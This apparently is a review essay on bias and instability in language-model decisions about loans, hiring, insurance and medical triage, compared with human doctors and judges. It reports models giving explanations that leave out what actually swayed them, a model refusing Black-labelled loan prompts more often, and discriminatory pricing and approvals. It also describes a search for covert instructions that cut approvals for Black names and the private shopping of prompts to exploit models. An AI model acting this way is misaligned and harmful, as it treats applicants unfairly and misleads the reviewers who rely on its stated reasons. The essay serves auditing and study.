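*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026), a hiring audit of more recent models, measured how much scores vary by chance. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times. On a 100-point scale, the typical variation between runs (the standard deviation) was 4.1 points for Luna and 1.4 for Sol. The team then added names or labels for gender, ethnicity and origin. The average gaps between groups were at most about 0.3 points in both models, and none was statistically significant.

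That is good news, but a finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence of fairness when a model's scores are unstable, because the noise can hide a small bias. The team also tested JEV, a specialised model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. Its gaps were about as small, up to 0.37 points, but many were significant because its scores varied by only 0.5 points between runs.

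Names and labels pushed 4% to 15% of Sol's top-five candidates off the shortlist, while rerunning the model displaced 18%. This comparison makes the effect of names and labels look relatively smaller than it was, because a rerun gave every candidate a new score and the audit changed only one candidate's score at a time. Still, if a firm ran the model only once, chance could substantially affect which applicants made the shortlist.

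### Emergency patients and children

Omar and colleagues ran a much larger medical audit, published in 2025, with nine older models and more than 1.7 million answers about emergency department cases. According to Saravi and colleagues' summary, the models more often steered patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward invasive procedures or mental health assessments. This creates a risk of unnecessary treatment and stigma, whereas the white-space and typo tests mainly raised fears of missed care. With so many answers, researchers can detect even tiny differences, so the size of the study is not evidence that the effect is large.

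Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, described two ten-year-olds who differed only in a label, such as race or family income, and asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which child had the higher risk of obesity. The chatbots chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White one.

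The model sees both children and has to compare them, so this isn't a paired audit. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, and among poorer children in many countries. A chatbot given no other information may be reporting statistics correctly when it names the group with the higher rate. The answers would be worrying if a clinic used them in place of a child's own weight and diet, but the study didn't test that.

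Its results for urban and rural children are harder to defend. When the researchers gave an urban and a rural child the same extra risk factor, such as too little sleep, the answer changed in 52% of the comparisons. A shared risk factor gives little reason to switch from one child to the other, though some of the changes may have been to or from "equal".

### Mortgage applications

The most detailed audit of lending is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024). The team has revised the paper several times, and slides from January 2026 under the same title (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) report the same main results. The experiment uses 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. Each appears with every combination of three invented credit scores (640, 715 and 790) and two race labels, giving 6,000 prompts. Each prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo,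 a leading model when the team ran the test in April 2024, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%.

The team estimates the effect of the label with a regression:

y = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + φ + u

Here y is the model's decision, Black is 1 if the applicant is labeled Black and 0 if labeled white, φ is a separate constant for each application, and u is the remaining error. The constant accounts for everything that stays the same across the six versions of an application, such as income and loan size. Because every application appears with both labels at every credit score, β₂ is the average difference between the paired decisions.

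The Black label lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points, as much as a 120-point drop in credit score would. GPT-4 Turbo approved 91% of the applications overall, so it must have rejected roughly 13% of those labelled Black and 5% of those labelled white. At least 8.5% of the pairs received opposite decisions, and these favoured the white label too often to be chance.

The label also raised the interest rate by 0.35 percentage points. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points, and the higher rate would add about $34,500 in interest over 30 years on an average loan.

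Bowen and colleagues found higher interest rates for Black applicants in all eight models they tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and were available in April 2024. The racial gap in approvals varied more between models. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, so it could not show a gap. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly every prompt labelled white but to only 74% of those labelled Black. When the prompt allowed an explanation, the model often wrote that race should play no part in lending if the applicant was labelled Black, but almost never if the applicant was labelled white. An audit that counted only usable answers would miss this difference.

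Names and cities used as proxies for race had much smaller effects on GPT-4 Turbo. More than 80% of people in a survey had associated each name with one race, and the cities compared were those with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state.

| Signal of race | Lower approval, percentage points | Higher interest rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 8.5 | 0.35 |
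| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | 0.3 (could be chance) | 0.06 |

The 1.3-point figure is more relevant to a product that receives names but no race field, though it comes from a model that newer ones have long since replaced. The city result is the weakest evidence of a response to race, because a lender might have economic reasons to treat two cities differently.

### The same model against real lenders

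Bowen and colleagues used real lenders' decisions as a benchmark. They matched 1,000 approved loans from 2022 to records of the borrowers' true credit scores and later payments, then compared what lenders had charged with what GPT-4 Turbo would have charged, with and without the borrower's race in the prompt. The adjusted figures account for credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value.

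| Who set the rate | Extra charged to Black borrowers, percentage points | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race hidden | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race disclosed | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The adjusted gaps for the lenders and for the model without race are small enough to be due to chance. Disclosing race to the model created a large gap that the lenders' own pricing did not have. This is a strong argument for leaving race out of the prompt, but a weaker one against using a model at all.

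The data are too thin to support the team's further argument that the extra charge made no business sense because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. After adjustment, Black borrowers' late-payment rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and only about 10% of all borrowers had paid late. A margin that wide suggests that the sample had only about 50 or 60 Black borrowers. The sample also contained no rejected applicants, so the comparison covers prices but not approvals.

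### Telling the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by putting the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, while leaving the race label in the prompt. The approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

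The instruction also lowered the rates offered to white applicants by about 0.11 points, so a lender who added it to correct for race would have changed its prices for everyone. The team tested both instructions only with stated labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether this one would close the smaller gap caused by names. A model can easily disregard a line that says "Race: Black", but it may have to recognise a name as a signal before it can disregard the name's influence.

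Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave 197 simulated mortgage applications to five open models that were current in July 2024. When the applications included a full set of financial details, changing the race label changed the interest rate for 17% to 42% of applicants, depending on the model, and rates for Black applicants were 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher on average. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran the models on their own computers with randomness switched off. They warn against relying on prompts alone.

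Cook and Kazinnik argue that the bias lies deep in the models' processing, so an instruction may mask it without removing it. They instead add a correction, called a control vector, to the numbers inside the model as it runs. This reduced the gap by a third on average and by up to 70%. The instruction did at least as well on GPT-4 Turbo, but the two methods were tested on different models with different prompts, so the figures don't show which is better.

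A more practical reason for caution is that the racial gap in the experiment could change direction with the prompt. When the prompt gave only a credit score and race, a model called Command R charged Black applicants 0.97 points less than white applicants. With the full application, it charged them 0.23 points more, so a developer who corrected its bias using the short prompt could have made it worse in the full one. Telling another model, Mistral, that it was a Black or a white loan officer also reversed its gap in the short prompt.

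The proxy test in the same study is less convincing. It replaced the race label with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. Brigham Young belongs to the Mormon church, so the models may have responded to religion.

Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in sets of three that differed only in a demographic detail. With reasoning switched on, the share of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5. There were probably only about ten sets, since these percentages are all multiples of 10, so the drop for GPT-5.5 would be a single set.

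### Fair decisions from a model that still registers race

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internals of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, which passed a paired audit. They gave it 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with typically white names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

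A model processes a prompt in layers, each producing a new list of numbers. The average difference between the lists for Black and white names grew through almost all of the 48 layers, then nearly vanished in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers while the model read applications with white names. Nearly all of the 32 approvals became rejections. Subtracting it for applications with Black names had little effect. In a second model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

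This shows that information connected with race persists inside the model and can change its decisions if someone amplifies it. It doesn't show that the information affects ordinary decisions, and the paired audit suggests that it mostly doesn't. The intervention was also strong, because it multiplied by 40 a difference that was originally about 1% of the size of the model's internal numbers. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But the differences between those names were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier had a weaker effect on the model's internal numbers.

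A test with rewritten instructions is closer to what could go wrong in a bank. Tripathy and Buckmann used another model to search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective instruction was to favour applicants whose name and region resembled those of successful past borrowers. With that instruction, Gemma approved 38% of applications with white names and 10% of those with Black names. Of the four instructions found this way, the two that referred to names produced the largest gaps. The other two mentioned only a familiar or established profile and produced gaps of 8 and 2 points.

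A compliance officer should notice an instruction to judge applicants by their names, but might approve one that favours applicants who resemble the lender's best customers. An audit of the model without the lender's instructions would miss both, so the lender has to test the model with those instructions and repeat the test whenever they change.

### Insurance claims and the audit's own prompt

An honest auditor can reach different verdicts on the same model by choosing different prompts. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage. They varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the prompt gave the claimant's name, and whether it included a written description of the accident.

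Every pair of gender categories was compared on the amount paid, whether the claim was eligible and how severe the damage was. Across all six models, nine of 432 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap.

| Name given | Description given | Significant gaps | Between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

An audit would have found no gaps in any of the six models if it had left out both the name and the description, or if it had included all the information but compared only men and women. GPT-4o accounted for seven of the nine gaps. When the prompt gave a name but no description, its average payout was $128 higher for men than for women, and $288 higher for claimants of unspecified gender than for women.

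Huang and colleagues conclude that audits must cover more gender categories and more kinds of prompt. The advice to vary the prompt is sound, but their results for gender are hard to interpret because each category had only one name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor). GPT-4o's higher payments for unspecified gender appeared only when the prompt included the name Taylor, so the model may have been responding to the name. Mortgage audits avoid this problem by using many names for each group.

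The counts also exaggerate how much the verdict depends on the prompt. A gap can be just above the threshold for significance with one prompt and just below it with another, even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Testing 18 combinations of model and outcome would also produce about one false positive on average, even if no model were biased. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had one significant gap, which may be due to chance, but GPT-4o had seven, which is too many for chance to explain.

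### Do written reasons reveal the label's influence?

If a model's explanation mentioned that an applicant's religion had counted, a loan officer could reject its recommendation. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads some of the cases and suggests features that might affect the decision.
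2. Another step writes two versions of each case, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. The search reports a hidden influence if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem when it rejected the application, and treated the same debts as outweighed by good credit when it approved. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who hadn't seen the other.

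The figure of 12.4% probably makes the model's explanations look less accurate than they were, because some of the flips were chance. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer to each version. Their significance test implies roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more toward approval than toward rejection. If the rest were random, religion decided only about 90 cases, and explanations that omitted it in the others were accurate. But even if all of the roughly 44 mentions of religion fell in those 90 cases, the explanations omitted it in about half of them.

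In a hiring task, some models also favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing gender or race. This is the opposite of the racial gap in the 2024 mortgage test, so a reviewer who checks only for harm to the traditionally disadvantaged group could miss it. But in most of the combinations of model and feature where the search reported no hidden influence, it had excluded the feature because the model cited that feature too often in its reasoning.

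*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do in related cases, but it includes a counterexample from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, both models chose not to, and their explanations cited a preference for inaction. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, both chose to swerve. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which models justified answers based on stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype.

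A reviewer therefore can't rule out a label's influence by reading the explanation. Running the application several times with and without the label is a better check.

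## Are doctors, judges and lenders steadier?

People also change their decisions for bad reasons, so defenders of decision software say critics should compare it with the present human process, not with a perfect decision-maker. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who complained that critics of biased algorithms forget how biased people are. Her examples were judges who rule differently when they are hungry or when the local football team has won. On this view, a clinic gains nothing by rejecting a model that changes its answers over irrelevant details if its own staff would have done so as often.

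Professionals can be inconsistent in two ways. One doctor may give different advice when the wording of a message changes, or two doctors may give different advice on the same message. The first is closer to what a perturbation test measures in a model. But a fair comparison between professionals and models has to count both, because patients rarely choose who reads their message. Their treatment may therefore depend on the staff rota, which is as irrelevant to their illness as a typing error.

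### Medical students and four models

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina and colleagues gave people and models the same altered cases. They wrote four new versions of each of 100 patient messages, using the gender and tone changes from the white-space study. They also turned 100 written case descriptions into simulated conversations and summaries. Including the originals, they had 800 texts. Three people read each text and made the same three decisions about care as in the white-space study. The four models from that study, all since replaced, made each decision three times.

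The human readers were 36 American medical students aged 24 to 29, so the results are weak evidence about experienced doctors. No student saw two versions of the same case, because a student who remembered the first version might have repeated the answer. Any difference in answers between versions therefore combines the effect of the wording with ordinary disagreement between students. For the patient messages, all three students agreed about 14 percentage points less often than all four models did, although a group of four has more chances to disagree than a group of three. The gap was not statistically significant.

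The study reports that gender and tone affected the models more than the students, while conversations and summaries affected the students more. The evidence on summaries is fairly clear. Students who read a summary recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original, and recommended tests or referrals 20% less often. The models' average advice hardly changed. The students' different advice may be sensible if the summaries had lost clinical information. Either way, a clinic that uses a model to summarise cases may be changing its doctors' decisions.

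The evidence on gender and tone is much weaker, because of how the study measured stability. It used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the changed one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the changed version, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 to 1. A model that recommends managing at home for 2 of 100 patients, and gives the same answers after a change of tone, scores 0.14. If the students recommend it for 50 of the 100 and the change of tone flips 20 of their answers, ten in each direction, they score 0.28, twice the model's score, even though the model changed no answers. The models in the study recommended managing at home very rarely, so they would have scored low even if they had never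 flipped an answer.

Other figures in the study suggest that colourful language strongly affected the students. On the 50 cancer messages, most of the models almost never recommended managing at home. The majority of students agreed with the majority of models on 38% of the original messages and 94% of the colourful ones, so the students must have gone from recommending home care for about 62% of these patients to about 6%. Different students read the two versions, which may explain part of the shift. A shift toward more care makes sense if readers take alarm as a sign of illness, but it doesn't fit the conclusion that people mostly ignored tone.

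### Practising doctors

In their 2026 follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues also tested ten practising doctors with an average of 12 years' experience. In cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same, all five models lost accuracy, while the doctors gained 0.8 points.

Limiting the comparison in this way is a reasonable check that the rewriting hadn't changed the medical content, but it makes the doctors look steadier than they were. It removes every case where the doctors' majority answer flipped but keeps cases where a model's answer flipped. Keeping only the cases where a given model's answer stayed the same would have reduced that model's loss to zero.

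The doctors' scores on the original messages show how much they disagreed with each other. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of the three doctors who read the message, and 90.5% of the doctors' answers did. At most one of three doctors can be outvoted on a yes-or-no question, so if 9.5% of the answers were outvoted, the doctors split two to one on 28.5% of the questions, and two doctors picked at random disagreed on about 19%. GPT-4o matched the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors, even though each doctor's own vote helped decide the majority.

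Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness, since the doctors were labelling cases on an online platform, not treating patients. Neither study gives a reliable figure for human steadiness that a regulator could use as an approval standard. Getting one would require the same doctors to read both versions weeks apart, or many more doctors to read each version.

### Survival and mortality

Doctors' choices can also depend on how the odds are worded. *Flipping Patients and Frames* recounts an experiment by Tversky and colleagues in which patients and Harvard physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better five-year prospects but carried a slightly larger immediate risk. Half the participants read the chances of surviving, and the other half read the chances of dying. Both doctors and patients chose surgery more often when the figures described survival.

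*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* also found the effect, but in people asked to imagine themselves as doctors or patients. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a study that found the effect in people who relied on the figures they were given instead of on personal experience. Experience may therefore weaken the effect, and a surgeon who has seen hundreds of outcomes might react less.

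*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that responding differently to logically equivalent descriptions isn't necessarily a mistake. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive may be hinting at a recommendation, and it isn't irrational to take the hint. Anyone who excuses doctors on this ground has to excuse a model that responds to the same hint. But the defence doesn't cover typing errors or stray white space, because they carry no hint about the treatment.

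### Random numbers in sentencing

The best-documented weakness of judges is anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges read about a crime and a sentence proposed by a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who saw a proposal of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who saw 12 months. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) reports that a number influenced legal professionals even when they knew it was random, and even when they had thrown the dice themselves.

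Procedural details can have similar effects. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which some judges first had to rule on whether a personal injury claim was worth at least $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not considered the question. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) found in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. Changing the unit is much like changing the format of a model's prompt, since it has no bearing on what the offender deserves.

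*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations.

| Studies included | A number compared with none | A high number compared with a low one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All, corrected for unpublished results | 0.40 | 0.62 |
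| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Legal professionals only | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and correcting for this removes about a third of the effect. The famous experiments were also small. The three in the dice paper had 42, 39 and 52 participants, and the margin of error around each result nearly included zero. Still, the evidence as a whole is hard to dismiss. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a register of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce a related effect, but the numbers in that study were shown too briefly to notice.

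Few of these experiments include a model, so most can't show whether professionals or models are steadier. In one exception, the war crimes appeal described earlier, a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced professional judges but not GPT-4o.

### The parole judges

Doleac's example of hungry judges comes from a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 parole decisions by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners had about a 65% chance of success at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. After the break the rate returned to 65%. Chatziathanasiou sets out three objections:

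- **Size.** The psychologist Daniel Lakens pointed out that an effect this large would be obvious in everyday life. Society would descend into minor chaos every day before lunch.
- **Order.** Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the cases did not come in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.
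- **Time.** Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge with six minutes left who avoids starting a long case will mostly hear cases that end in refusal. Andreas Glöckner simulated judges who never tired but stopped before a case that would overrun, and their approval rate also fell sharply toward the end of a session.

Chatziathanasiou concludes that nobody should use the study to justify using AI in courts. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, the change would have created new risks without fixing a real problem.

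The dispute continues. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed newly collected decisions from 2005 to 2008 and found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. The pattern held both among prisoners who had lawyers and among those who did not, and there was little sign that time management was the main cause. Two of the paper's four authors also wrote the original study, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The order of cases may have some effect, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a credible estimate of hunger's effect.

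If irrelevant factors do influence judges, they probably matter most in close cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million US asylum decisions, argues that such factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant facts. Irrelevant changes to a prompt also flip models' answers mostly in close cases.

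### Underwriters, lenders and employers

An insurance customer's premium can depend heavily on which underwriter handles the file. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same risks independently. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while executives had expected about 10%.

Audits that vary applicants' names show that lenders and employers also discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. When Hanson and colleagues (2016) emailed US mortgage officers under different names, a Black name reduced replies as much as a credit score 71 points lower. With GPT-4 Turbo, a Black name had the same effect as a score only about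 18 points lower, if the effect of credit scores is roughly linear. The comparison is rough, because answering an email isn't the same decision as approving a loan. But it suggests that a lender who gives the model applicants' names but not their race may not add much bias to what its staff already have.

Records of real decisions are harder to interpret than audits, because the cases differ. *Access to Justice via Parole* examined 2,361 Israeli parole cases and found lower odds of release for the minority group, but only after adjusting for other factors.

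### One model in many offices

Even if a model changes its answer no more often than people do, its errors may be distributed differently. Suppose a creditworthy applicant has a 10% chance of wrongful refusal at each of five lenders. If the lenders err independently, the chance that all five refuse is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same prompt, and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same either way, but with the shared model, every applicant who is wrongly refused by one lender is refused by all five.

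Human discrimination is easier to escape than discrimination by a language model. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination, so an applicant rejected by one of these companies could do better elsewhere.

Sensitivity to the lender's wording can reduce the problem. If five lenders word their questions to the model differently, an applicant gets five partly independent decisions. This doesn't help when the irrelevant feature comes from the applicant, such as a name or a habit of writing in lower case. These features also raise the most serious fairness concerns.

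### Exploiting people and models

Lawyers can exploit people's weaknesses too, since demanding more money is free and works on professionals as well as juries. In the pooled studies, the sum a plaintiff demanded had a larger effect than most other anchors, and Bystranowski and colleagues note that attorneys could use their findings to calibrate demands.

But a lawyer gets only one attempt with each judge, in front of an opponent who can object. Someone shopping for prompts can make thousands of attempts in private, and a phrase that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. A model is therefore much easier to exploit than a person with the same average flip rate, unless the operator controls the wording or limits the number of attempts.

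### Questioning and appeal

A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and the doctor can reconsider, order another test or admit a mistake. A judge has to give reasons, which a higher court can reject. Both can lose their jobs. A model can produce reasons on request, but it can't lose a job or a licence, so the people who chose it or relied on it have to take responsibility.

Asking for an explanation is less useful for finding the influence of an irrelevant feature. The legal professionals in the dice experiments knew that the number was random, yet their sentences still moved toward it. A judge's honest explanation may therefore leave out the real cause, and models' explanations often do too.

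An appeal is more useful because somebody else decides the case again. Appeal judges have their own weaknesses, but they may not have seen the same anchor. An appeal to another copy of the same model may repeat the error. A deployer can solve this by sending appeals to human reviewers, but that helps only people who know something has gone wrong and have time to complain.

Some objections to AI judges would remain even if the models were perfectly stable. The legal scholar Winter thinks solutions to discrimination and opacity exist or are on the way, but sees no clear way to protect judicial independence. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, argues that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible. If Paar is right, flip rates can't settle whether a model should decide court cases. These arguments apply much less to a tool that sorts a clinic's messages.

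### Retesting and correction

The best argument for models is that testers can measure their inconsistency directly. A judge who sees the same case twice may remember it, but a tester can send a model the same case 1,000 times with no memory of earlier runs. Individual people also make too few decisions for an ordinary audit, whereas a model can decide thousands of matched pairs of cases in an afternoon. If a judge hears 100 cases from each of two groups and grants about half, a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups could easily be chance.

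Models can also be quicker to correct than people. A lender can delete the race field from every prompt at once, or add an instruction like the one that closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. With human decisions, a clerk can remove names from a file before a loan officer reads it, and Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges. But these remedies only work if each office follows them, and anchoring is hard to prevent when the law requires the parties to name a sum.

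Correcting a model centrally also spreads any side effects to everyone who uses it, and a vendor's update can bring back a fault that an earlier test had ruled out. Doctors and judges change too, but a hospital doesn't replace all its doctors at once. To keep the advantage of easy testing, the hospital has to stay on one version of the model or repeat the tests after every update.

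## Does sensitivity in tests predict failures in use?

Flip rates are easy to measure, and they would help predict how a model will do in a clinic or a bank if unstable answers were more often wrong or if steadier models did better work. Real failures traced to irrelevant features would also support using flip rates this way. The evidence on whether unstable answers are more often wrong is fairly good, but the evidence on steadier models and on real failures is thin, mostly indirect and nearly all medical.

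### Unstable answers are more often wrong

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether an answer that survives an irrelevant change is more likely to be right. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of each question. Before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then scored how similar the two sets were:

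C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original, answers to the altered versions)

D is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't use the correct answer. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 16 models. A useless score would get 0.50 and a perfect one 1.00.

| Test | Added sentence (C3) | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
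|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Writing code | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Short factual questions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| School statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Stability helps predict correctness on most of these tests, and does so far better than the model's stated confidence. On the statistics questions, though, it was little better than chance, partly because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. None of the tests is medical or legal.

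Repeating the identical prompt worked slightly better than paraphrasing it on all six tests. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. The result also suggests that many flips happen because the model can't answer the question reliably, and that rewording is only one of several ways to expose this. If so, a flip is a useful warning about the case but weak evidence that the wording caused it.

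### The same wrong answer every time

For some models, flips don't even indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. Gemma 2, whose answers in Hariprasad's test were steady but often wrong, missed 61% of the licensing exam questions where its answers agreed in all five prompt styles. On the other questions, its most common answer was wrong 59% of the time.

A consistent answer can also be right for a bad reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) scored how faithfully six models explained their clinical answers. The explanations averaged 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. The paper suggests this is because models can reach the right option by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language. Such a model may answer correctly however the question is reworded and still fail when a real patient doesn't fit the shortcut.

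### Sending unstable cases to a person

A clinic could still run the model repeatedly on each case, act on its answer when the runs agree, and pass the case to a nurse when they don't.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gives figures for estimating how well this would work. The study repeatedly asked small medical models licensing exam questions, without rewording them, and sorted the questions by whether the answer was stable and whether it was right. The table applies the nurse rule to one of these models, a medical version of Llama 3 8B.

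| | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to a person | 12% | 40% |
| Share of all wrong answers caught | 18% | 54% |
| Wrong answers among the rest | 26% | 22% |

At the higher temperature, the nurse would check 40 questions in every 100 and find 15 errors. Checking 40 at random would find about 11, so checking the answers that flip is only modestly better. The nurse would miss the other 13 errors per 100 because those answers were stable. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the rule would still miss any that the model makes consistently.

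Asking each question in more wordings would catch more errors but create more work. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 15% to 30% of general test questions received at least two different answers across six wordings. If staff received a warning each time answers differed, they might stop reading the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, describes the need to redesign an early tool to intervene at key decisions without causing this "alert fatigue".

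### Do steadier models do better?

A lower flip rate is an unreliable guide for a buyer who wants to know which model will make fewer mistakes at work. More accurate models tend to change their answers less often when the options in exam questions are reordered, but this compares one test result with another, and there are exceptions. Of five models tested on patients' cases, MedGemma was both the steadiest and the least accurate.

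Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared models' consistency with how often they repeated mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed clinical errors. To test consistency, they asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something that met a condition, such as a valid example of a medical concept. Each model then had to judge whether its own output met the condition.

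The models that gave more consistent answers repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for exam accuracy (p = 0.036). A model that scored 0.2 higher on the consistency scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic.

This result is a reason not to buy a model for its consistency, but it provides little evidence about flips. A model that approves of almost anything it reads would look consistent in this test and would also overlook errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate that tendency from consistency. With only ten models, one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern. The association also weakened substantially without one of the twelve tests, which concerned answers supported by incomplete reasoning.

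Better evidence would come from changing one model's flip rate and leaving everything else alone. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close. It describes retraining a medical model to give the same answer to paraphrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The number of questions on which the answer flipped fell from 23 of 158 to 7, but accuracy didn't improve, with 130 questions answered correctly compared with 133 before. If buyers start choosing models by their flip rates, vendors can train for a low rate in the same way, and the rate will then be an even weaker guide to accuracy.

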